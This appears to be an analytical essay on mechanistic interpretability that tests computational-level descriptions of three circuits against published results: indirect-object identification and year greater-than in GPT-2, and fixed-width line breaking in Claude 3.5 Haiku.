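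If the model only discarded repeated names, it would have no name left and should choose "John" about half the time. If it followed the subject rule perfectly, the added sentence should make no difference. Repetition clearly affects the choice, but the model still gets most of these prompts right, which the three-step procedure cannot explain.

Other prompts are even harder to reconcile with the procedure. When "Mary was happy" comes between the opening and the gift, GPT-2 small still answers "Mary" with about 89 per cent confidence. In each of 128 pairs of prompts, one prompt repeated the recipient's name in the name of a park, such as "Mary Park", and the other used a neutral park name, such as "Cedar Park". The model preferred the recipient in 94.5 per cent of the prompts that repeated the name and 95.4 per cent of the neutral ones.

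The heads' activity on the park prompts suggests where the procedure goes wrong. The duplicate-token heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as they normally respond to the second "John", but the subject-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". So detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it, and something else must determine which repeated name the model avoids. On Wang and colleagues' harder prompts, by contrast, the subject-inhibition heads attended to both repeated names, which fits the higher error rate.

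These results count against the procedure more than against the function. The 23.4 per cent are real mistakes, because English readers have no trouble seeing that Mary gets the milk. A strict reading of the error requirement would take them as evidence against the subject rule. But Wang and colleagues designed these prompts because the circuit relies on detecting repetition, and the errors appeared where they expected them, which gives the errors a lower-level explanation. (Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit.)

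### Heads that also choose colours

The claim that the model solves the problem of finding the recipient also requires this problem to be a separable part of predicting text. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found much the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, then tested whether the model also uses it for a second task. In that task, the model reads a description of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them.

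Twenty-five of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task mattered for both. Three inhibition heads and a negative name mover mattered only for names, and three other heads mattered only for colours. Those three collect information about the question and steer the copying heads towards the right colour, whereas the inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name.

On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and the model made no new mistakes.

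The improvement shows that the copying heads respond to the same kind of signal whether the candidates are names or colours. They attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of the names circuit predicts. The improvement does not show that the model could have solved the task unaided, because the experimenters had to know the answer to intervene.

Merullo and colleagues concluded that part of the circuit is a general means of copying one item from a list of options. Shared heads alone wouldn't prove this, because the same head could do different jobs in different tasks, but these heads do the same job in both. That job is better described as a function that takes several candidates and a signal about which to prefer or avoid, and returns one candidate. Finding the indirect object is one use of this function. *Case Study* raises the possibility that the task is a special case of coreference,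 and the colour results suggest that the shared part is more general still.

A model trained only on the names task also learns a much simpler mechanism. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), a model with one layer and two attention heads learned a symbolic version of the task perfectly. The paper argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complicated because those models have many other tasks.

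This also weakens the normative account. The use of "himself" explains why the signal should point away from the subject, but not why the model should copy something from a list. The obvious reason for copying is that writers keep returning to people and things they have already mentioned. That is true, but like the similar reason for induction, it would support many different functions.

### Errors that depend on the names

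The original templates always make clear who receives the object, so preferring the subject's name is a mistake. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all of the roughly 9 million prompts that the templates produce with the opening names in one order. The model preferred the subject's name in 1.348 per cent of them.

The mistakes cluster on particular names. When Lisa is the subject and Katie is the recipient, the average gap is 0.02, compared with about 1.8 when Lisa gives something to anyone else. Lisa's other difficult pairings are with Alicia, Michelle, Samantha and Lindsay. In English, it is just as clear who gets the drink when the two people are Lisa and Katie as when they have other names.

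All five partners have women's names, and GPT-2 small may represent these names so similarly that a signal to avoid "Lisa" also suppresses "Katie". Patching could test this guess at the cause. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of prompts with the wrong preference falls to 0.044 per cent. This is some evidence that the errors come from the small model's limitations rather than from its computing a different function.

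### Which answers count as right

Every result so far for the names task compares two names. This amounts to giving the function a range of two possible outputs, although a language model can output any token. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to study models, shows what the comparison leaves out. On a prompt in which John gives away a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small assigns these probabilities:

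| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mary | 70.1% |
| the | 4.7% |
| John | 4.5% |
| them | 4.1% |
| his | 2.7% |
| her | 1.2% |

"John" is the only clear mistake here. The word "the" could begin "the shopkeeper", "his" could begin "his mother", and "her" may well refer to Mary. The articles and pronouns among the ten most probable tokens have a total probability of about 15 per cent, over three times that of "John". The tutorial recommends comparing the two names because this leaves out the separate choice between a name, a pronoun and an article.

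That is sensible for tracing a circuit, but it makes the function narrower than "predict the next word". The choice of names to compare also matters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) adds an unrelated third name to the comparison, because an intervention that lowers "John" relative to "Mary" may also raise the third name.

Exact matching goes to the other extreme. It allows any token as an output but accepts only the recipient's name as correct, so even "her" counts as a failure. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), the language model OLMoE preferred the recipient to the subject on 99.6 per cent of prompts, but the recipient's name was its most probable token on only 58.6 per cent. On about 41 per cent of prompts, function words or punctuation outranked both names. (The same paper gives GPT-2 small only 57 per cent on the two-name comparison. That is hard to reconcile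 with Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent, or with the 100 per cent in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026).)

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) uses exact matching only for tasks with one clear correct answer. For other tasks, it compares right tokens with wrong ones and ignores the rest. It treats identifying the indirect object as a task with one clear answer, and reports that models do unusually badly on it. The probabilities above suggest that the task belongs in the other group. Wang and colleagues' figures also suggest this, since the recipient's name is almost always more probable than the subject's but has an average probability of only 49 per cent.

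### The keys

The difference between the two measures matters for interpreting a May 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model continue 300 prompts by taking the most probable token at each step. They counted a success only if the first word was the recipient's name, and the model succeeded on 79.7 per cent of the prompts. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues reported no exact-match accuracy, so the two results cannot be compared directly.

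Each prompt used one of eight objects, and most of the failures involved "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, or 93.3 per cent. With the other seven objects, which included a drink, a book and the flowers, it failed on 19 of 255, or 7.5 per cent. Across five sets of randomly generated prompts, the failure rate for the keys ranged from 75 to 93.3 per cent.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for a cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys. They suspected that the wrong sense of "keys" was interfering with the choice of name. But when they removed the feature, successes on the keys prompts fell from three to two out of 45. A different feature was also most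 strongly associated with failure in each of the other four sets of prompts, and they dropped the explanation.

A likelier explanation is grammatical. People often follow "keys" with "to" and the thing the keys open. After "John gave the keys to", a writer might continue with "the car" and name the recipient later or not at all. "A drink" and "a book" rarely take "to" in this way. Even if "to" introduces the recipient, the recipient could be "the landlord" instead of a name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report what GPT-2 wrote in the failed cases. Their first explanation assumed that it wrote the wrong name, but they scored "the" and "John" as the same kind of failure.

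If this explanation is right, most of the failed continuations should begin with "the", and the recipient's name should still score higher than the subject's. Other nouns that often take "to", such as "the answer" or "the invitation", should cause similar failures, while "the coins" should not. Changing the wording to "John handed the keys over to" should prevent most of the failures, because "to" can then only introduce a recipient. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's outputs, so anyone can check how the failed continuations begin.

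If they do begin with "the", the model fails where the prompt is ambiguous, and the function is at fault because its range allows only one answer. Researchers could fix the function by having it assign a probability to each permissible continuation. They could also exclude nouns that take "to" from the domain, as long as they identify those nouns from a dictionary and not from the model's failures. If GPT-2 wrote "John" instead, the errors would count against all three rules, because the object John gives doesn't affect whether he is the giver.

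## Predicting a later year in GPT-2

Arithmetic seems to already have a function that describes another behaviour of GPT-2 small. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model unfinished sentences about events, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and recorded which two digits it predicted next. Any number from 33 to 99 makes sense there, so they described the operation as greater-than.

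They built the sentences from one template and 120 nouns for things that last, such as "siege" and "dynasty". The start years ran from 02 to 98 in each century from the 1100s to the 1700s. These limits come mostly from GPT-2's tokens. The model reads a common year, such as 1700 or any year in the 1900s, as a single token, but it reads 1732 as "17" followed by "32". In ordinary text a separate "00" never follows "17", so it would be unfair to expect the model to predict one. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out the single-token years. They also left out 01 and 99, so that every prompt would have both a right and a wrong answer. (Elsewhere they give the pool as 768 years between 1000 and 1899, although these limits allow only 679.)

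Their main score adds up the probabilities of all the later years and subtracts the rest. If s is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the end year y, then:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > s} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \le s} p(y)$$

Over 10,000 prompts, the total probability GPT-2 small gave to later years was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total it gave to the wrong years. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the wrong years together received at most about 9 per cent on average. The model's most probable answer was always a later year.

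### Seven heads and four MLPs

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, using a copy of each prompt in which the start year ended in 01. It consists of seven attention heads and the last four of the model's 12 MLPs. The heads attend to the start year and pass it to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 affects the output mainly through the other three MLPs.

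When everything outside the circuit received the 01 prompts, the score was still 72.7 per cent. Hanna and colleagues report this as 89.5 per cent of the original score, though the rounded figures give 89.0 per cent. When they gave the 01 prompts only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6 per cent, meaning the model gave more probability to years that were too early. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced one of these prompts by a different method and also found that MLP 10 and one of the same heads were involved.

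No single neuron in an MLP can make the comparison. A neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores to the possible end years, and the start year only affects how strongly it does so. The cutoff between wrong and right years has to move with the start year, which takes several neurons with different patterns:

$$\text{score}(y \mid s) \approx \sum_i a_i(s)\, w_i(y)$$

Here wᵢ(y) is neuron i's fixed pattern, and aᵢ(s) is the neuron's activation for start year s. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 add up to a rough version of greater-than.

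Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether this mechanism reflects general knowledge about numbers or a memorised list of which years come after which. They suspected something in between. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* offers some evidence for memorisation. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, trained a more readable substitute for GPT-2's MLPs and found a feature that affected the predicted years only when the start year was 11. But the researchers chose their features using a single prompt, whose start year was 1711.

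In Marr's terms, a memorised list and a general procedure are two algorithms, and the functions they compute differ only on prompts that the list doesn't cover.

### Later years and likely years

"Greater than" usually describes a comparison between two numbers, but GPT-2 receives only one number and has to supply the other. The simplest function that fits the name takes a start year and returns the set of all later years in the century. Under this later-year rule, 42 and 99 are equally good answers for a start year of 41.

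Another possibility is that the model estimates how long things last. This function takes the start year and the kind of event, and returns a probability for each end year. If the length of an event doesn't depend on when it began, the probability that an event of kind n ends d years after its start is:

$$P(s + d \mid s, n) = \frac{P_n(d)}{\sum_{k=0}^{99-s} P_n(k)}$$

Pₙ(d) is the share of such events that last d years. The sum is needed because the "17" at the end of the prompt already limits the answer to the same century. Nearly all the probability should fall within a few years of the start for a siege, but it should be spread over decades for a dynasty.

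GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year. The duration function predicts this drop, which the later-year rule doesn't explain. Hanna and colleagues themselves suggested that the model had learned typical durations from its training text.

Their scores could not have shown this. A model that answered 99 every time would score 100 per cent on probability difference. Hanna and colleagues saw this problem and added another measure, the probability of the year just after the start minus that of the year just before it. GPT-2 averaged 6.0 per cent on this measure, compared with about 1 per cent for a model that always answers 99. But a model that spread its probability evenly over all later years would average about 5 per cent and would also score 100 per cent on probability difference, so only the shape of the distribution is evidence against the later-year rule.

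The evidence for the duration function is also incomplete, because nobody has shown that the noun affects GPT-2's predictions. Hanna and colleagues averaged over all their nouns, and Goodfire left the noun's influence to future work. The probabilities would drop in the same way if GPT-2 used one typical duration for every noun. Comparing the predictions for "siege" and "dynasty" after the same start year would take minutes and would settle this.

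The later-year rule may well be one step in the circuit's computation. MLPs 9 and 10 favour all later years almost equally, which resembles the rule, and MLP 11 seems to add the limit on duration. But that would not make the rule the computational-level explanation, because a claim about one step is algorithmic-level, and the function of the whole circuit would still include the limit.

The name of the task doesn't settle the matter either, because researchers have used it for different functions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) accepts any later year. *Certified Circuits* (2026) accepts only the year immediately after the start, so that 1800 is right after 1799 and 1840 is wrong. After a start of 41, the functions treat possible end years like this:

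| Function | 42 | 55 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any later year | Right | Right | Right |
| The next year | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Probable end of a war | Likely | Less likely | Very unlikely |

Newer models don't resolve the question. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* tested three models with about a billion active weights, each of which predicted a later year on 99.6 per cent of prompts. Removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year lowered that rate by 69 percentage points in one model, 5 in another and less than 1 in the third. The models therefore rely on different parts to produce the same behaviour, which Marr's separation of levels allows. But the experiment counted every later year as correct, so it could not show whether the models' predictions were alike in any more specific way.

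### What makes a later year the right answer

The normative reason Mechanistic Validity gives for this circuit is that English constrains the order of years in phrases of the form "from X to Y", so a model that broke the order would predict text badly. This is true, and it is a more specific fact about language than those given for the names task. It explains why earlier years are wrong, but all three functions in the table avoid earlier years, so it is not a reason to prefer any one of them.

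The training objective favours some rules over others. Suppose that every war that began in '41 ended within 15 years, with each end year equally common. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 58 later years would give the true end year only about a quarter of the probability that it could have. Training penalises that, so the later-year rule is not the best way to predict text, even though it never permits an impossible answer. The next-year rule does even worse whenever a war lasts longer than a year.

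The duration function does much better, but its justification depends on how long different events last and how writers record them, as well as on the order of events. For example, writers may round uncertain dates to the nearest five years. Goodfire found a feature that favours end years with a last digit of 0 or 5, which would help predict what people write but not compare numbers.

These facts also make the problem harder to separate from the rest of language modelling. A reader who sees that a war lasted from 1756 to 17-something may well think of the Seven Years' War and answer 63. The best prediction then depends on knowledge of that war and hardly at all on how long wars typically last. The later-year rule is easy to separate from historical knowledge because it leaves out most of what makes an end year probable. A computational-level claim about this circuit has to give up some of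 that separation or some accuracy.

One compromise is to define the problem as estimating how long events typically last, but only for prompts that don't identify a real event. This restriction would be reasonable because a researcher could check the start years against a list of known wars before running the model.

### Eleven sentence frames

Mechanistic Validity uses this case as its example of a valid computational-level claim and concludes that the evidence meets all three requirements. This conclusion relies on the claim that researchers tested the circuit on 11 sentence frames, with pairs of years from 1000 to 2000, and that it was accurate on all of them. It also relies on the claim that the failures cluster at a boundary where the problem itself is ambiguous.

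Neither statement matches what Hanna and colleagues reported. They found the circuit with one template and described success on a few other kinds of prompt. Counting every kind of prompt in the paper and its appendices gives about 11, but GPT-2 answers five of them incorrectly. The tests also left out years in the 1900s, which are single tokens in GPT-2.

The boundary is presumably the start year. A war can end in the year it began, so "32" may not be wrong after 1732, though Hanna and colleagues counted it as wrong. The duration function would remove this ambiguity by giving "32" the probability of such a short war. But they did not report that failures cluster at the start year. They reported a sharp cutoff and said that 98.6 per cent of the model's five most probable answers were later years, without saying where the other 1.4 per cent fell.

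The same website contradicts itself about this circuit. In a separate case study, Mechanistic Validity calls the result a "structural-level claim with algorithmic aspects" and lists the circuit's performance in diverse syntactic contexts as untested. The case study also credits Hanna and colleagues with finding "successor heads" and testing the circuit on months, but neither is in their paper. Its overview page, *Case Studies*, ranks the evidence as only "causally suggestive". The three requirements may still be good, but the favourable verdict on this case is not evidence that they work.

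### Wars that start after they end

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit works beyond their template. GPT-2 small also predicts larger numbers when an event "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and when the price of a luxury item ranges from $1732 to an amount beginning with $17. The original circuit alone recovers 98.8 per cent of the model's performance on the first kind of prompt and 88.9 per cent on the second. For a rising list of years, such as "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17", it recovers 67.8 per cent, and adding one MLP and two heads raises this to 90.3 per cent.

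Then they reversed the order of events. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the answer cannot be greater than 32, but GPT-2 predicts numbers above 32. It makes the same mistake after "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7", although years BC count down. The original circuit recovers over 90 per cent of the model's behaviour on both kinds of prompt. Interfering with the circuit improves the answers, because the circuit pushes them in the wrong direction.

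These prompts are not ambiguous. A tradition could conceivably last from 732 BC to AD 750, but a siege or a coma could not, and nothing can end before it starts. The errors therefore do not meet the requirement that failures occur where the problem is ambiguous or ill-defined.

GPT-2 also fails on a prompt that states the comparison explicitly. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats the start year's last two digits, "32", and it does the same for other start years. The circuit would have given a correct answer here, but the model uses a different set of heads and MLPs. This failure counts more against the later-year rule than against the duration function, which covers only prompts about events. The failures on reversed wars and years BC count against both, since those prompts are about when events began and ended.

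To test whether some other function could account for the mistakes, Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 sequences of random years from the same century, for which any continuation would be acceptable. After a short sequence, the model mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. The same circuit produced this preference, which faded as the sequence grew and was gone after 20 numbers.

This suggests a rule that has little to do with wars: after a number, predict a somewhat larger one, unless there is enough evidence that the numbers don't rise. Numbers in English ranges and lists usually rise, so the rule would help predict text. Like the housefly's shortcut, which fails on falling leaves, it would fail on the reversed wars.

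The rising-number rule covers more of GPT-2's behaviour than the other functions do, but not all of it. After a falling list such as "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16", the model divides its probability roughly evenly between smaller and larger numbers. The rule was also devised after the errors were known, so it needs a new test. One possible test is the prompt "The population of the village fell from 1732 to 17". If GPT-2 predicts numbers above 32, it is following the usual direction of numbers regardless of the verb. If it predicts smaller ones, the rising-number rule is wrong or needs an exception for words like "fell".

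### When narrowing the domain is fair

A defender of the original claim can reply that the reversed wars lie outside the function's domain. The claim was about events that last from one year AD to another, and the model does well on those prompts. Every function has a limited domain, so failing outside it is not a fault, just as it is not a fault in a cash register that it can't divide.

Whether the reply is fair depends partly on how the defender decides which inputs to exclude. Hanna and colleagues excluded 1700 and the 1900s because of how GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which they could check without looking at the model's answers. This was a good reason to leave those years out of the experiment, but not out of the function, because a reader who knew nothing about tokens would not see why a war could not end in 1700. In one test that avoided the restriction, they removed the final "17"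 and let the model supply the whole year, and it put about 89 per cent of its probability on valid continuations.

The exclusion of reversed wars and years BC looks different. The reason for predicting a later year was that events end after they begin, which is equally true of these cases. The prompt about 732 BC even has the form "from X to Y", which Mechanistic Validity mentions in its normative reason. A theorist who accepts a reason should expect the function to cover every case the reason covers. Someone defending the exclusion could limit the reason to years AD, but would then need some fact about language that makes years AD a separate problem.

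The defender also has to treat successes and failures alike. The prompts about prices and rising lists differ from the original template as much as the reversed wars do, so someone who limits the claim to the template cannot also cite success on those prompts as evidence of a general ability. Hanna and colleagues were more careful about this than those who have promoted their result. They reported both the successes and the failures, and warned other researchers that the choice of dataset effectively determines the scope of what a study can explain.

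Some of the failures can legitimately be excluded if the inputs that cause them almost never occur in GPT-2's training text. Marr set aside Braddick's stereograms because real surfaces practically never produce such images. Similarly, a researcher could count how often the training text gives the end of an event before its start. If this almost never happens, errors on reversed wars are weak evidence about whether the function suits the text. The case for excluding years BC seems weaker, since they are common enough in writing about ancient history, but a count would show how common.

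Otherwise the defender needs to explain the errors at a lower level, as Marr did when he treated some errors as a matter of performance rather than competence. The discovery that the same circuit produces the errors is part of that explanation, but it doesn't explain why the circuit becomes active on the wrong prompts, a question Hanna and colleagues left open. Until someone can predict which other prompts will activate the circuit, the errors count against the claim that GPT-2 computes the end years of events.

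In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by asking six newer models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They compared each model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Each pair of numbers has exactly one right answer, so durations don't matter. Every model was right at least 98 per cent of the time. The Qwen models relied on one or two late attention heads, whereas other families spread the work more widely.

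Greater-than is clearly the right function for that question, because answering it correctly means computing greater-than. But people rarely write such questions, so the result is weaker evidence about what a model needs to predict ordinary text. The war sentences used to test GPT-2 are closer to ordinary text, but the right function for them depends on how long wars last.

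## Breaking lines at a fixed width in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Much of the text that language models train on has lines of limited length. In emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles, a new line often starts when the next word would exceed the character limit. The newline is a token like any other, so a model that can work out where lines end will predict such text better. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts these line breaks.

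Suppose that a line can hold k characters and already has i. If the next word needs j more, counting the space before it, the function is:

$$\text{output a newline if } i + j > k; \text{ otherwise output the word}$$

In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, k is 50. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third has reached 42 with "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would add 9 characters including the space and bring the line to 51, so the line should break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which should stay on the same line because it would bring the line only to 46.

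The domain is text wrapped at a constant width. The rule could be written as a lookup table, but the model isn't given the current line's length, the line width or the next word's length. Its input tokens carry no information about their length, so it has to count the characters. It also has to infer the width and predict the next word.

### Inferring the width and the word

Each finished line limits what the width can be, because the page had room for that line but not for the next word as well. In the aluminum example, the first line has 49 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "the", would have made it 53. The width is therefore between 49 and 52, and the second line doesn't narrow this down.

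So the example is ambiguous. "Aluminum" followed by a full stop needs a width of 52. If the four possible widths are equally likely, the line should break with a probability of 75 per cent, and a reader who knows that people like round numbers would put it higher. Haiku gives the newline 79 per cent, which seems a sensible response to the ambiguity rather than a sign that it grasps the rule poorly.

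Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines to estimate the width. They suggest it might use the longest line so far, or an average that favours recent lines. These are different functions, but both tend to underestimate the width, because wrapped lines are usually a little shorter than the limit. In the example, the longest line is 49 and the plain average is 48. The best estimate would also use the words that didn't fit on those lines.

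The next word is uncertain too. If the width and the next word are independent, the correct probability of a newline is:

$$P(\text{newline}) = \sum_w P(w)\, P\big(k < i + j(w)\big)$$

Here P(w) is the probability that w would be the next word if the line had no limit, and j(w) is the number of characters it needs. Suppose a line has eight characters left and the next word is "steel" with a probability of 40 per cent, "aluminum" with 35 and "titanium" with 25. The most likely word fits, so a model that considered only that word would continue the line. But the other two don't, so a newline has a 60 per cent probability and is the better prediction.

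Haiku doesn't seem to follow this formula. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. If Haiku had only moved probability to the newline from the words that were too long, the words that fit would have kept their probabilities, but the two sets of predictions were quite different. Removing the newlines also makes the text look like a different kind of document, which could account for some of the difference. Late in the network, the features that promote a newline respond when the single most likely next token is too long. This suggests that Haiku computes something closer to the simpler rule, which gives the wrong answer in the steel example.

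### Why lines break where they do

The normative reason is that wrapped text makes newlines predictable. In the simplest case, a program inserted them by applying this same rule. This reason is much stronger than those for the names and years tasks because it rules out other functions. A model could break each line after the same number of words as the previous line, or whenever fewer than five characters remain. Both rules would often work, but they are wrong wherever their results differ from the wrapping program's.

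The reason is weaker for text that a typesetter has hyphenated or set in a font with letters of different widths. The problem is also only partly separable from the rest of language modelling, because the comparison uses only lengths, but finding the length of the next word requires predicting the word.

The wrapping rule also constrains the word after a break. If a line ends 10 characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least 10 letters, because a shorter word would have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that track how much room was left on the previous line. A model that had only learned to end lines at about the right length would not need these features.

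If this reason explains why models learn the function, a model that rarely saw wrapped text in training should be bad at it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of models on web pages wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 predicted a newline at only 19.7 per cent of line endings, while Pythia-410m, which is about a quarter of its size, predicted one at 63.8 per cent. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data. This is plausible, since Pythia's training text includes code, court opinions and emails, while GPT-2's came from web pages.

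Size also matters, since a smaller Pythia model scored 36.1 per cent. The test covered only places where a line should end, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would have scored 100 per cent. Training identical models on text with different amounts of wrapping would isolate the effect of the data.

### How Haiku counts

Attention heads in Haiku's first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last newline. Each head makes a crude estimate from the number of tokens, corrected for unusually long or short ones, but their combined estimate is fairly accurate. At each newline, the model also records the length of the line that just ended.

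Other heads compare the running character count with the line length. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, and their combined output distinguishes these cases. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the expected next word. A linear cutoff on these two quantities could distinguish places where the line should break from places where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time.

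Gurnee and colleagues tested the count by removing the part of the model's activity that carries it. Haiku became much worse at predicting newlines, but its other predictions hardly changed. They also replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum example with other counts. Changing the activity in only six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar count in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. At a width of 150, the model's first predicted break came an average of 7.6 characters too early or too late. Removing three dimensions that carry the count raised this error to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

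### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activity for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. The researchers argue that this is a good way for a network to store such a number. If the counts lay along a straight line, either the largest would need enormous values or neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. Giving each count its own dimension would take too many dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while avoiding both problems. An attention head can also rotate the curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which is how the model detects that the end of the line is near.

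This explains why the network represents the count as it does, but not why it computes this function. The same reason applies to any quantity that a network has to store precisely in little space, and similar curves appear for dates and colours, which have nothing to do with line wrapping. A word processor stores the count as an ordinary whole number and breaks lines in the same places. In Marr's terms, the curve is like the choice of numerals in a cash register. Gurnee and colleagues describe the curve as optimal, but to infer from this that breaking the line is the right thing to do would be level inflation.

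Either reason could also fail without the other. If text weren't wrapped, counting characters for line breaks would serve no purpose, though the curve would still be an efficient way to store a count. If networks had unlimited room, efficiency would no longer be a reason to use the curve, but lines would still end where they do.

An experiment by Todd and colleagues suggests that the exact shape matters less than having a clear count. They fine-tuned Llama to bring its internal count closer to a chosen shape, without training it on the correct line breaks. Averaged over widths up to 300, the error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3 when the target was a helix and to 8.4 when it was an evenly spaced straight line. This doesn't show that a straight line would work as well on its own, because the training adjusted one direction of the model's activity, and the count could still curve in the others.

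### Counting down to other limits

Models may also use this mechanism for tasks other than wrapping text. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads responded at different, overlapping stages of the sentence, and their combined output grew smoothly as the sentence approached its required length.

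The model also used unstated lengths. After two random strings of equal length, it predicted that a third would end at about the same point. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced its activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from a prompt with shorter strings, it predicted that the third would end early. The counts and target lengths lay on matching curves, as in Haiku. In ordinary documents, the heads' output also suggested a countdown near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, but this evidence is only correlational.

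So the shared part might be better described as a function that takes the current position and a target length and returns the distance left. This would be the right function to compute because many things in text have a predictable length. Breaking lines would then be one use of it, with the length of the next word as an extra input, much as finding the indirect object was one use of a more general way of copying. Nobody has shown that Haiku itself uses the same heads for tweets and for wrapped lines.

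### Breaks that come too early

Both the line width and the next word can be ambiguous, so errors should be most common when either is uncertain. Haiku's results fit this prediction, since at every width tested it places newlines well by the third line, once it has seen a couple of examples. Llama's errors were also larger when it had seen few earlier lines.

But ambiguity doesn't explain all of Llama's errors. With one to three earlier lines in the context, its average error was 32.9 characters. After Todd and colleagues fine-tuned it on wrapped documents, that error fell to 6.8. The earlier lines held the same information as before, so the original model wasn't making the best use of them.

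A defender could answer that fine-tuning also removed an ambiguity. In ordinary text, a newline after one short line might belong to a poem, a list or the end of a paragraph. Every document in the fine-tuning set was wrapped prose, which ruled out those possibilities. The original model sometimes broke lines 40 to 100 characters too early, and some of those breaks may have been reasonable predictions of a paragraph's end. Todd and colleagues had removed all the original paragraph breaks, so such a prediction always counted as a mistake. If this is the explanation, the very early breaks should mostly come after full stops.

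### Two at signs

Gurnee and colleagues also deliberately caused the model to make errors. They noticed that some of the heads that count characters, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, instead attend to "@@" in a diff. A diff lists the changes programmers have made to a file, and "@@" marks the start of a block of changes. Attending to this marker is useful because the character count may need to start after it.

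When they put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and it disrupted Haiku's prediction of a newline. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs reduced the probability of a newline only moderately, but a few reduced it much more, including ">>", "}}" and "||". Most of these few come from code or separate one piece of text from another. The pairs that reduced the probability most also tended to draw the heads' attention away from the newlines.

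The experimenters compare these errors to visual illusions, such as the one where arrowheads change how long a line looks. The comparison is fairly good in one respect, because the errors have a direction. When asked directly which of two lines was shorter, Haiku seemed to measure a line containing "@@" only from that marker onwards.

The simplest explanation is that the errors are a side effect of the algorithm. Adding "@@" to the sentence doesn't make the width any less certain, and a wrapping program would count the marker as two ordinary characters. Still, it seems wrong to treat these errors as evidence against the wrapping function, as a strict reading of the third requirement would, because they have a convincing lower-level explanation. Gurnee and colleagues knew what the heads do in diffs before they tried the marker in prose, and they expected the marker to distract the heads. For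 GPT-2's reversed wars, by contrast, nobody could predict which prompts would set off the circuit. If this explanation is right, the requirement should allow errors on unambiguous inputs when they can be predicted from the algorithm.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest another possibility, that Haiku is misapplying what it has learned about the meaning of such markers. If "@@" usually appears in diffs, starting the count there could be a good guess when the kind of document is uncertain, just as a preference for slow motion could be a good guess when a pattern is faint. The errors would then come from ambiguity after all, and the third requirement could stay unchanged.

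Someone who limits the function's domain to wrapped prose can't also blame the errors on the possibility that the text is a diff. For that explanation to work, the domain would have to include diffs, and the function would have to specify where the count starts in each kind of document. A diff also seems a poor guess for a passage about chemical elements, and it is hard to see why "}}" should restart the count at all.

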